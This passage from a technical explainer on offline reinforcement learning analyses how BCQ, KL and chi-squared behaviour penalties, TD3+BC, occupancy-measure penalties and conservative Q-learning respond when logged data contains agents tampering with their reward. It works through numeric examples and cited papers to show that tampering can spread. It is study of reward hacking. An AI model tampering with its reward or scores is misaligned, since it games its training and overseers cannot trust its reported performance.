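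Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) criticise BCQ on this point in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, although they are concerned with unlucky data rather than tampering. In small test problems, they found that BCQ and similar methods could get worse as the log grew, because rare states began to appear and the methods relied on the few records of them. The methods recovered when the logs were very large, but larger logs wouldn't help them recover from tampering.

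Their remedy is to count how often each state and action occur together in the whole log, and to give any pair below a minimum frequency a value of zero. In their experiments the minimum equalled ten records. This test alone would be a poor defence, because ten tampering records in 10,000 would pass. But a designer could require both conditions, so that tampering needed at least ten records in a state and a share above 23.1 per cent. The policy would then also avoid honest work in states with fewer than ten records, since every action there would have a value of zero.

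## Penalties for departing from the logged behaviour

BCQ either allows an action or forbids it. *Behaviour regularization* allows every logged action, but charges the policy for drifting away from what the logged agents usually did. In each state s, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_b)$$

Here π_b is the behaviour policy. D is a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two policies are the same and grows as they differ more, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty. The method amounts to imitation when λ is very large and is close to plain Q-learning when λ is near zero.

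Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many such methods into one framework, BRAC (behaviour-regularized actor critic), in order to compare their parts. An actor-critic method trains two networks, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that holds the policy. BRAC leaves the choice of divergence open. A common choice is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

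$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

Its unit is the nat, because it uses natural logarithms.

### How the KL penalty reweights the log

With the KL divergence, the best policy has an exact formula. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another can't improve the objective, so the marginal value of probability must be the same for every action. That marginal value is Q(s,a) − λ ln(π/π_b) − λ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

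$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

The learner takes each action's share of the log, multiplies it by e^{Q/λ}, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. (Implicit Q-learning uses a similar exponential weighting when it turns values into a policy.)

In the 10,000-decision example, this multiplies the odds of tampering by e^{Δ/λ}, where Δ is the value gap. Suppose tampering makes up 1 per cent of the log and has a recorded reward of 1.0, so the gap is 0.4. At λ = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.49 and the policy tampers in 1.5 per cent of its decisions. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 54.6 and the policy tampers in 35.5 per cent, so its average intended reward is 0.387, compared with 0.594 in the log.

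| Tampering share | Reward 1.0, λ = 1 | Reward 1.0, λ = 0.1 | Reward 1.0, λ = 0.05 | Reward 100, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.5% | 23.0% | 67.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 35.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 74.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 27.2% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

Every figure is higher than the share it started from. As long as tampering has the higher logged value, a KL-regularized policy tampers more often than the agents that made the log, whatever λ is. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result behind this, that the penalised policy always does at least as well on the logged reward as the policy it is tied to, and gives zero probability to any action which that policy never takes.

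As with BCQ, the outcome depends on the share of tampering among the logged actions in a state, and a larger log with the same share changes nothing. Unlike with BCQ's threshold, the size of the false reward also matters. Tampering becomes the more likely action once the false reward exceeds the honest one by more than λ ln((1−p)/p), where p is the tampering share. At λ = 1, that gap is 4.6 for a share of 1 per cent, 9.2 for 0.01 per cent and 13.8 for one in a million. Making tampering a hundred times rarer therefore raises the required false reward by only about 4.6, which an agent that can write its own score can easily reach.

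A larger λ reduces tampering, but it also limits what the policy learns about honest actions. Suppose the log has one tampering record in 10,000, with a reward of 100. Keeping the policy's tampering below 1 per cent then takes a λ of about 21.5. In the earlier state with honest actions worth 0.9 and 0.6, a policy with that λ picks the better action 20.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent in the log, so it has learned almost nothing. At λ = 0.1 it picks the better action 83 per cent of the time, whereas BCQ would never pick it. But the same λ turns a 1 per cent share of tampering into 35.5 per cent.

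### Penalising the value as well as the policy

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply the penalty. *Policy regularization* applies it only when updating the actor. A *value penalty* also subtracts it inside the Bellman backup, so a state has a lower value if exploiting it requires departing from the logged behaviour.

This penalty does not keep a policy from seeking out states where it can tamper if the reward for tampering is large enough. In the earlier example, the policy chooses between a state with a 1 per cent tampering share and a state where the reward for honest work is 1.0. If the reward for tampering is 100 and λ is 1, the first state has a value of about 100 under policy regularization and 95.4 under the value penalty, which again deducts 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The policy chooses the first state under both versions. If the reward for tampering is only 1.0,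 that state has a value of about 0.61 under both versions, and the policy chooses the other one.

Their experiments used five logs for each of four simulated robots. Each log held a million transitions from a partly trained policy with added noise. Many simple variants of BRAC did well. The experiments also compared a fixed λ with the approach of BEAR, an earlier method that raises λ when the divergence exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise. The fixed λ had a modest but consistent advantage. With BEAR's recommended limit, λ rose throughout training, which suggested that the divergence almost always exceeded the limit.

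The penalty strength, λ, significantly affected the results, so several values were tried for each method and the one whose policies performed best in the real environment was kept. Where tampering is possible, choosing λ this way has the same drawback as tuning BCQ's number of candidates by reward, and the designer would choose too small a value.

### TD3+BC, a penalty on distance

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced the idea to one added term. It starts from TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movement, and adds behaviour cloning (BC), another name for imitation. The policy outputs a single action π(s), and training maximises

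$$\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}-c\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2$$

where a is the logged action and c is the weight on imitation. Dividing by the average size of Q in the training batch, a detail that *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes, keeps the balance between the two terms steady when a task has large rewards throughout. With this one change, TD3 matched the best offline algorithms of the time.

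Hu and colleagues interpret the squared term as a KL penalty on a policy with Gaussian noise around its output. In a log that mixes honest work with tampering, though, the squared term behaves differently from the formula above, because it depends on how far an action is from the logged ones and hardly at all on how often the log contains it. Suppose honest work means a motor setting of 0.3, tampering means 0.9, and tampering makes up a share p of the log. Moving the policy from honest work to tampering then adds 0.36c(1 − 2p) to the average penalty, which is 0.353c when p is 1 per cent and 0.360c when p is one in a million. If tampering began at 0.34 instead, moving the policy there would add less than 0.002c.

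With a 1 per cent share and a false reward of 1.0, any c above 1.9 makes honest work the better choice. With a false reward of 100, c has to exceed 177. At one in a million it has to exceed 460, because so few tampering records barely raise the average that Q is divided by. Rarer tampering is therefore harder to suppress, which is the reverse of what a designer would hope for. (These figures compare the two settings directly. Training moves the policy in small steps, and it may never reach a distant setting even when that setting scores higher.)

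*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that TD3 also reduces overestimation by using the lower of two critics' estimates. Like BCQ's pair of Q-networks, this does little to keep a policy from learning tampering.

### Choosing a better policy to stay close to

Behaviour regularization works poorly when the logged agents were mediocre, because the penalty keeps the policy close to their behaviour. Hu and colleagues showed this by training imitators on the top, middle and bottom 5 per cent of logged episodes, ranked by reward, and then training a separate policy to stay close to each imitator. The policy kept close to the top imitator did far better than the one kept close to the bottom imitator.

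This filter does harm when the log contains tampering. If tampering makes up 1 per cent of decisions and earns the highest logged reward, all of it falls in the top 5 per cent and makes up 20 per cent of that subset. At λ = 0.1, the learned policy then tampers in 93 per cent of its decisions, up from 35.5 per cent.

Their own algorithm starts with the behaviour policy as its reference, finds the best penalised policy, and makes that the reference for the next round. They prove that in small problems this converges to the best policy using only logged actions. That guarantee is the method's appeal, but it is a problem when the logged actions include tampering. Each round multiplies the odds of tampering by e^{Δ/λ}. At λ = 1 and a gap of 0.4, a tampering share of 1 per cent passes one half in the 12th round, and a share of one record in 10,000 does so in the 24th. Their version for larger problems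 keeps part of the original penalty because training was unstable without it, and that part would limit the drift towards tampering.

### Why KL charges so little for rare tampering

The formula's weakness comes from how KL prices departures from the log. Another divergence, *chi-squared*, prices them very differently:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)=\sum_a\frac{\left(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

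Suppose only one decision in a million in the log is tampering, and its reward is 100. The table lists the penalty for raising the rate of tampering to various levels, before multiplying by λ.

| New rate of tampering | Gain in logged reward | KL cost | Chi-squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 50% | 49.7 | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 100% | 99.4 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

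If the logged agents tampered once in a million times, a policy that always tampers incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, and a chi-squared penalty of about a million. A policy that tampers 1 per cent of the time, ten thousand times the logged rate, incurs a KL penalty of only 0.08 nats, because KL averages the log-ratio over the new policy's actions, and 99 per cent of those are honest. In the state with honest actions worth 0.9 and 0.6, shifting towards the better action for the same penalty raises the reward by only 0.05. A learner limited to a small KL penalty therefore gains nearly 20 times as much logged reward by tampering occasionally as by getting better at the task.

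The solutions differ accordingly. With two actions, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty tampers at a rate of

$$p+\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{2\lambda}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The rate grows in proportion to the false reward, where KL's odds grow exponentially. One value of λ doesn't mean the same thing for both divergences, so a fair comparison sets each to be equally useful for honest choices. A chi-squared λ of 0.038 picks the better honest action 83 per cent of the time, as KL does at 0.1. With a false reward of 100 and a share of one in a million, the chi-squared policy then tampers in 0.13 per cent of its decisions and the KL policy in practically all of them. With a false reward of 1.0 and a share of 1 per cent, the rates are 6.2 and 35.5 per cent.

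The chi-squared penalty protects only against tampering that is rare relative to the size of its reward. At these settings, the chi-squared policy tampers every time when the share is 1 per cent and the gap is above 7.6. It also tampers every time when the share is 20 per cent and the gap is 0.4, a case in which the KL policy still leaves 7 per cent of decisions honest.

### False rewards with no natural ceiling

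*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about the weakness of KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a language model to score well with a reward model, while a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Designers hope the penalty will limit the damage when the reward model is wrong.

Whether a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying close to the starting policy depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential. By the theorem, if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any budget ε, some other policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. The language-model version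 requires that each action lead to one definite next state and that the reward depend only on the final state. Text generation satisfies both conditions because each token is added to the text so far and the reward model scores the finished answer.

The proof moves a little probability onto extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million times. Raising that to 1 per cent adds about 20 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion times. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. As the threshold rises further, the KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero. The chi-squared divergence stays near 100 in both cases, though it too would shrink towards zero if the tail fell more slowly than 1/t².

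If the high rewards come from errors and the true value of the answers is light-tailed, a policy of this kind has an enormous average reward but is no more useful than the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think the outcome depends on how training unfolds, but argue that a hard cap on KL probably leads to catastrophic Goodhart, because once rewards are very large, a policy loses little reward by giving up quality to get more extreme errors.

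They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound. Reward tampering severely violates the independence condition, because the agent gets its high reward by tampering instead of doing the task.

To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, one based on the small language model Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats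 and raised average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the theorem describes large gains in reward with little divergence. They couldn't search all the possible sequences, which number more than 10^2000, and they warn that later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

These measurements are fairly weak evidence about tampering, because a reward model's outputs stay in a modest range on most text, while a tampering agent can write any number the format allows. Strictly, no finite log can be heavy-tailed, because it has a largest reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the same about finite sets of text, and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values. For a penalty with a fixed λ, a single record with a reward of 100 may be large enough.

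Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, and Atari researchers routinely clip rewards to between −1 and 1. But clipping can also distort the task. The paper's example is a trading program whose true profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, its largest gains and losses would count no more than smaller ones that also reach the limit.

A later theoretical paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), replaces KL with a Rényi divergence. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence bounds reward inflation if the reward's tails are sub-Weibull, a condition that allows some heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t². The Rényi divergence of order 2, for example, equals ln(1 + χ²). If the probability of tampering rises from one in a million to 1 per cent, this divergence is 4.6, while KL is 0.08.

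### Penalising the states a policy reaches

All the penalties described so far compare the actions two policies take in a given state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that this comparison can miss harm, because small changes in action add up. In its simulation of a diabetes patient, the reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the original policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

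They prove that the problem arises for a broad class of divergences between actions, including KL and chi-squared. In the proof, the original policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step, and never returns. The new policy doubles that probability. If it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the KL divergence between the policies is 0.004 nats in the good state and zero elsewhere. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from a half to two thirds. Scaling the penalty on actions cannot rule out such cases.

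Their remedy compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair, so it depends on which states the policy reaches as well as which actions it takes. When an episode has only one decision, as in the 10,000-decision log or a chatbot's single answer, penalising differences in occupancy is the same as penalising differences in actions.

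The guarantee uses a chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Write R for the intended reward, R̃ for the *proxy*, the reward that the learner actually maximises, and J for a policy's average reward. Let r be the correlation between R and R̃ over everything the original policy does, and σ the spread of each reward there. If r is positive, and the new policy keeps to state-action pairs that the original policy visits, then

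$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the intended reward has certainly improved. Maximising it amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the penalty as holding the policy closer to the logged behaviour when the correlation is weak. The square root reduces the penalty for rare actions, but it is still about 1,000 for a policy that always takes an action that was logged once in a million times.

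Tampering makes the condition on r hard to meet. In the 10,000-decision example, the correlation is −1 at any tampering share, because the action with the higher logged reward has the lower intended one. The correlation can be positive in a more varied log. Suppose half of the honest decisions have a reward of 0.2 and half have a reward of 1.0, all correctly logged. If tampering has a logged reward of 1.0, the correlation stays positive until tampering makes up two thirds of the log. If its logged reward is 100, the correlation turns negative when tampering reaches 0.27 per cent of the log. Computing r also requires knowing the intended reward for at least a sample of decisions.

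Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. A policy trained on the proxy alone parks a car on the motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway can move quickly. In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The third environment is the glucose simulation. For RLHF, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The last environment, a small grid world, is the closest to tampering. A robot should water tomatoes, but when it stands in a sprinkler it perceives every tomato as watered and receives the proxy reward for them.

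The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), with occupancy measured over states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
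| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Penalties on actions prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations they produced no real improvement on the original policy. Penalising occupancy made a large difference for glucose, where the choice of divergence hardly mattered. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage over KL in the tomato world, but the gap is somewhat smaller than the table suggests because one KL setting scored 7.32 in the full results. KL gave the best pandemic result, −10.24, when the penalty counted only the states visited.

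In RLHF, the chi-squared and KL policies had similar median win rates, but the KL policies' rates varied much more. When a language model compared the trained policies' answers with the original's, the chi-squared policies won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons in all five runs. The KL policies ranged from 12 to 54 per cent because one of them had learned to exploit the proxy.

The scores depended more on the strength of the penalty than these medians show. In the tomato world, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy scored 9.04 at a coefficient of 0.0025 but 0.60 at 0.001, and the lower score is worse than using no penalty. The table uses the coefficient with the best true reward for each method, and a designer who has only the tampered reward can't choose it that way.

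All of these experiments are online, and Laidlaw and colleagues left offline methods to future work. In every round, their algorithm runs both the current policy and the original one, trains a network to tell their states and actions apart, and uses the network's output to estimate the penalty. An offline learner can't run its new policy, so it would have to estimate that policy's occupancy from the logged transitions. Those estimates are likely to be least reliable for states and actions that rarely appear in the log.

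## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the value of actions the log rarely contains

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies pessimism while fitting Q. It lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy takes much more often than the logged agents did, so the policy avoids them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed CQL in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. (Aviral Kumar, the lead author, is not the Kumar of REALab.) CQL needs no separate model of the behaviour policy, and *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls it one of the most widely adopted baselines.

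### The loss, term by term

In each round of training, the learner looks for the Q that minimises the following loss, averaged over the logged states:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term lowers Q on actions that the current policy π is likely to take. The second has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises Q on actions in the log. The squared term keeps Q close to the Bellman target, which is the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The constant α weights the first two terms.

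If the learner stores Q in a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an exact answer:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose tampering makes up 1 per cent of the 10,000-decision log and α is 0.1. A policy that always tampers does so 100 times as often as the logged agents, so the value of tampering falls by 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9, from 1.0 to −8.9. If the policy never tampers, the value rises to 1.1.

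CQL keeps lowering the value of an action missing from the log for as long as the policy gives that action any probability, because no target in the data counteracts the reduction. It should therefore work well against tampering that nobody logged. A single tampering record changes this by supplying a target of 1.0.

The term that raises the value of logged actions also raises the value of recorded tampering. It adds the same α to every logged action's value, whether the action has one record or 9,999, because rarity weakens the upward push and the pull toward the action's target value in the same proportion. The term therefore doesn't change the difference in value between tampering and honest work. It only favours both over actions outside the log.

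### How often the policy ends up tampering

The policy shifts towards whichever action has the higher value, and the shift lowers that action's value. It settles when the two values are equal. If p is the tampering share, x the policy's own rate of tampering and Δ the value gap, that happens when

$$\Delta=\alpha\left(\frac{x}{p}-\frac{1-x}{1-p}\right)\quad\text{or}\quad x=p+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}\,p(1-p)$$

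up to a maximum of 1, which x reaches when p = α/Δ.

| Tampering share | Reward 1.0, α = 1 | Reward 1.0, α = 0.1 | Reward 100, α = 10 | Reward 100, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.014% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 24.0% | 52.2% | 100% |
| 20% | 26.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The policy's tampering rate grows in proportion to the false reward, as it does with a chi-squared penalty. As with the KL penalty, the size of the log does not affect this rate, and the policy tampers more often than the logged agents did, no matter how large α is.

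Raising α also limits how much the policy can improve on the log. In the earlier state with honest actions worth 0.9 and 0.6, the logged agents pick the better action 20 per cent of the time. CQL picks it 68 per cent of the time at α = 0.1, 24.8 per cent at α = 1 and 20.5 per cent at α = 10. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly states that, in its own extension of CQL, a very large α pulls the policy towards the logged behaviour without necessarily bringing it closer to the best policy.

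Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest CQL value maximises logged return minus α times a chi-squared divergence. At a 1 per cent share and α = 0.1, that policy tampers in 3.0 per cent of decisions, whereas the formula above gives 5.0 per cent. The figures differ because the theorem evaluates each policy with its own penalised Q, while training improves the policy against a Q that is treated as fixed. In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) derive a related loss whose implied penalty is the KL divergence. With that loss, the odds of tampering would grow exponentially with the false reward.

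The policy settles only if it changes slowly. A policy that jumped to the better action each round would tamper when the value of tampering was 1.1, stop when it fell to −8.9, and then start again, so the final policy would depend on when training ended. One of the paper's theorems assumes slow policy updates for a related reason. In the paper's robot experiments, the policy's learning rate was a tenth of the Q-network's.

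A designer with a set of trusted records could apply the upward push only to the actions in those records. If only honest work gets the push, the policy's rate of tampering becomes (Δ/α)p(1−p). At α = 1 this is 0.4 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent, which is below tampering's share of the log. But Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the rest of the loss is unchanged, pushing up the values of actions drawn from any distribution other than the logged one can invalidate CQL's lower bound.

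### A lower bound on the logged return

That lower bound is the main theoretical result. Let V be a policy's true value in a state and V̂ the value that CQL estimates for it, averaged over the actions the policy takes. With high probability,

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)\le V^{\pi}(s)-\alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_b}-1\right]\right]\!(s)+\left[(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}}\right]\!(s)$$

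The matrix P^π describes how the policy moves between states, and the factor (I − γP^π)⁻¹ adds up a quantity over the states the policy visits, with later states counting for less. The middle term is the penalty, and its inner average is the chi-squared divergence. The last term allows for sampling error. In it, n is the number of records in a state, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C is a constant that depends on how noisy the data is.

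V̂ is therefore a lower bound if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error. With no sampling error, any positive α is enough. The theorem also assumes that the learner penalises the same policy it evaluates, that every action has some probability in the log, and that Q is stored exactly. It bounds only the policy's average value, so Q can still overestimate single actions. A simpler loss without the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but it underestimates more and did worse in the paper's tests.

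In the 10,000-decision log, V is the expected logged reward. The penalty averages to zero over the log's actions, so if the policy converges while still using both actions, V̂ equals the average logged reward in the state. At a 1 per cent share and α = 0.1, V̂ is 0.604. This is below the policy's logged return of 0.620, so the bound holds, but above its intended return of 0.570.

V̂ is not a lower bound on the intended return for any α. A larger α leaves V̂ at 0.604, but the policy tampers at least as often as the log, so its intended return can't exceed the log's 0.594. When the false reward is 100 and α is 1, V̂ is 1.59, which is below the logged return of 99.4 but above the intended return of 0.004.

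The inflated estimate also affects earlier decisions. In the earlier choice between this state and honest work worth 1.0, CQL values this state at 1.59 or more when the false reward is 100. That minimum is far below the 95.4 that the KL value penalty gave, but it still ranks this state above honest work. Any false reward above 40.6 produces the same ranking, however large α is.

Tampering breaks the proof's assumption about rewards, as it did for the count-based rule. The proof assumes that the average logged reward for an action with n records is within C/√n of the true reward. If "true" means intended, the assumption fails once there are more than C² tampering records.

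Kumar and colleagues also prove that the policy maximising the penalised return is, up to a sampling error, at least as good as the behaviour policy. At α = 0.1 that policy has a higher logged return than the behaviour policy (0.612 against 0.604) but a lower intended return (0.582 against 0.594). They note that a smaller α is needed as the log grows, and that extremely small values suffice in the limit. If tampering made up 1 per cent of the logged actions and earned a false reward of 1.0, a designer who lowered α in this way would get a policy that always tampers once α reached 0.004.

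Experiments with CQL support its lower bound where rewards are correct. On three logs from the simulated Hopper robot, CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 below the policy's actual return. Taking the lowest estimate from groups of 2 to 20 Q-networks overestimated the return by thousands or more.

### The version people run

The usual implementation replaces the first term of the loss with log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), the *log-sum-exp*, a smooth version of the maximum over actions. The penalty on each action is proportional to exp Q(s,a), so it is largest for high-valued actions, regardless of the current policy. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this form as better controlled in practice than penalizing sampled actions evenly.

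This changes the result for tampering considerably. In the two-action state, the values are equal when the penalty gives each action a weight of one half, so tampering has the higher value only if

$$\Delta>\alpha\,\frac{\tfrac12-p}{p(1-p)}$$

A policy that always takes the highest-valued action, as in Q-learning, therefore switches from never tampering to always tampering at a particular share. The table gives that share for several values of α, including the 0.5, 1 and 4 that Kumar and colleagues used on Atari games.

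| α | Switch to tampering, reward 1.0 | Switch to tampering, reward 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 40.4% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 2.0% |

Against a false reward of 1.0, this is much better protection than the first formula suggests. At α = 0.1 the policy would even choose the better of the two honest actions every time, while rejecting tampering up to a share of 11 per cent. BCQ rejected the better action. But BCQ's threshold of 23.1 per cent didn't depend on the false reward, and here a reward of 100 lowers the threshold about two-hundredfold. (The Atari version builds on a learner that doesn't use a plain squared error, so its thresholds would be somewhat different.)

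The robot version trains a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). If tampering makes up 1 per cent of the logged actions and its false reward is 1.0, such a policy would tamper in 4.4 per cent of decisions at α = 1 and 19.2 per cent at α = 0.1. So the same loss and log can lead to no tampering or a lot of it, depending on how the policy uses the values to choose actions.

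The threshold also depends on the number of actions. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) trains a healthcare retrieval system with CQL on 11 possible actions. If one of the 11 were tampering and honest work were spread evenly over the other ten, the threshold at α = 1 would be 6.6 per cent of logged actions instead of 40.4. Part of that system's log comes from an agent that chose uniformly at random. Such an agent takes each action 9.1 per cent of the time, so a log made only of its choices would exceed the threshold.

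When actions are continuous, the learner has to estimate the log-sum-exp from samples. Kumar and colleagues draw ten actions uniformly and ten from the current policy in each state. If tampering occupies a thousandth of the action range, ten uniform draws include it about 1 per cent of the time. The penalty would then apply to tampering mostly after the policy had begun to choose it, and the estimate would be noisy until then.

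### Letting the algorithm choose α

Kumar and colleagues got their best robot results by adjusting α during training. The designer sets a threshold for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average Q of logged actions. α rises when the difference is above the threshold and falls towards zero when it is below. In one maze task, this version succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fixed α of 5.

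In the two-action state this removes the protection. With a false reward of 1.0 and a 1 per cent share, the difference is 0.91 before any penalty. The paper's budgets were 5 and 10, so α would fall to zero and leave plain Q-learning, which always tampers. With a false reward of 100 and a budget of 5, α would stop rising at about 0.95, with tampering valued at 6.6 and honest work at 1.5. When the two actions have equal value, the difference is only ln 2, or 0.69, so under any larger budget α stops rising while tampering is still valued above honest work.

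This comparison is harsher than practice would be. For a robot with six motors, each with settings from −1 to 1, the size of the action space alone adds 4.2 to the difference, which is most of a budget of 5. The learner also averages the difference over the whole log, so the α applied to a rare state with tampering in it depends mainly on the other states.

Kumar and colleagues chose the budget by checking whether the predicted values stayed stable, without running the policies. With a budget of 2, α sometimes climbed into the millions, and with 10, values on human demonstrations sometimes diverged upwards. Choosing this way doesn't favour whichever setting earns the most tampered reward, which is one advantage the budget has over the settings of BCQ and the behaviour penalties.

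### Networks that generalise between actions

When a neural network changes its value for one action, it also changes its values for similar actions. If honest work is a motor setting of 0.30 and tampering begins at 0.34, the penalty on tampering and the increase for honest work partly cancel. A large enough network with enough training could still separate the two, but a smaller or briefly trained one might not. Generalisation can also spread the false reward from logged tampering to similar methods that aren't in the log, and the penalty lowers the values of those methods only when the algorithm samples them.

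The theory gives limited guidance here. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear models, and to networks by approximating each small training step as linear, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. Both extensions require α to be large enough to offset the model's errors.

The CQL experiments show that deep CQL is good at following the most successful agents in a mixed log. On Hopper data from a random policy and an expert, it scored 110.5, about the same as when it learned from the expert alone. Imitation scored 10.1, and the best of the other methods scored 11.1. In a log that pools honest agents with tamperers, the tamperers would be the most successful by logged reward.

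## Implicit Q-learning: learning only from logged actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed implicit Q-learning (IQL) to compute values in training only for state-action pairs in the log. CQL, by contrast, estimates values for unlogged actions and then lowers them. Because IQL never assigns a value to unlogged tampering, the network can't overestimate it and training can't steer the policy towards it. But IQL has no penalty for rarity, so if the log contains one record of tampering and 9,999 of honest work, IQL doesn't lower the value of tampering for having less data behind it.

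### Three losses and an expectile

IQL trains three functions: Q, a state value V(s), and the policy. Q minimises this squared error, averaged over the log:

$$\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

This is the usual Bellman backup with V(s') in place of the maximum over next actions. V therefore has to approximate the value of the best logged action in s', and it does so by minimising a lopsided squared error:

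$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2$$

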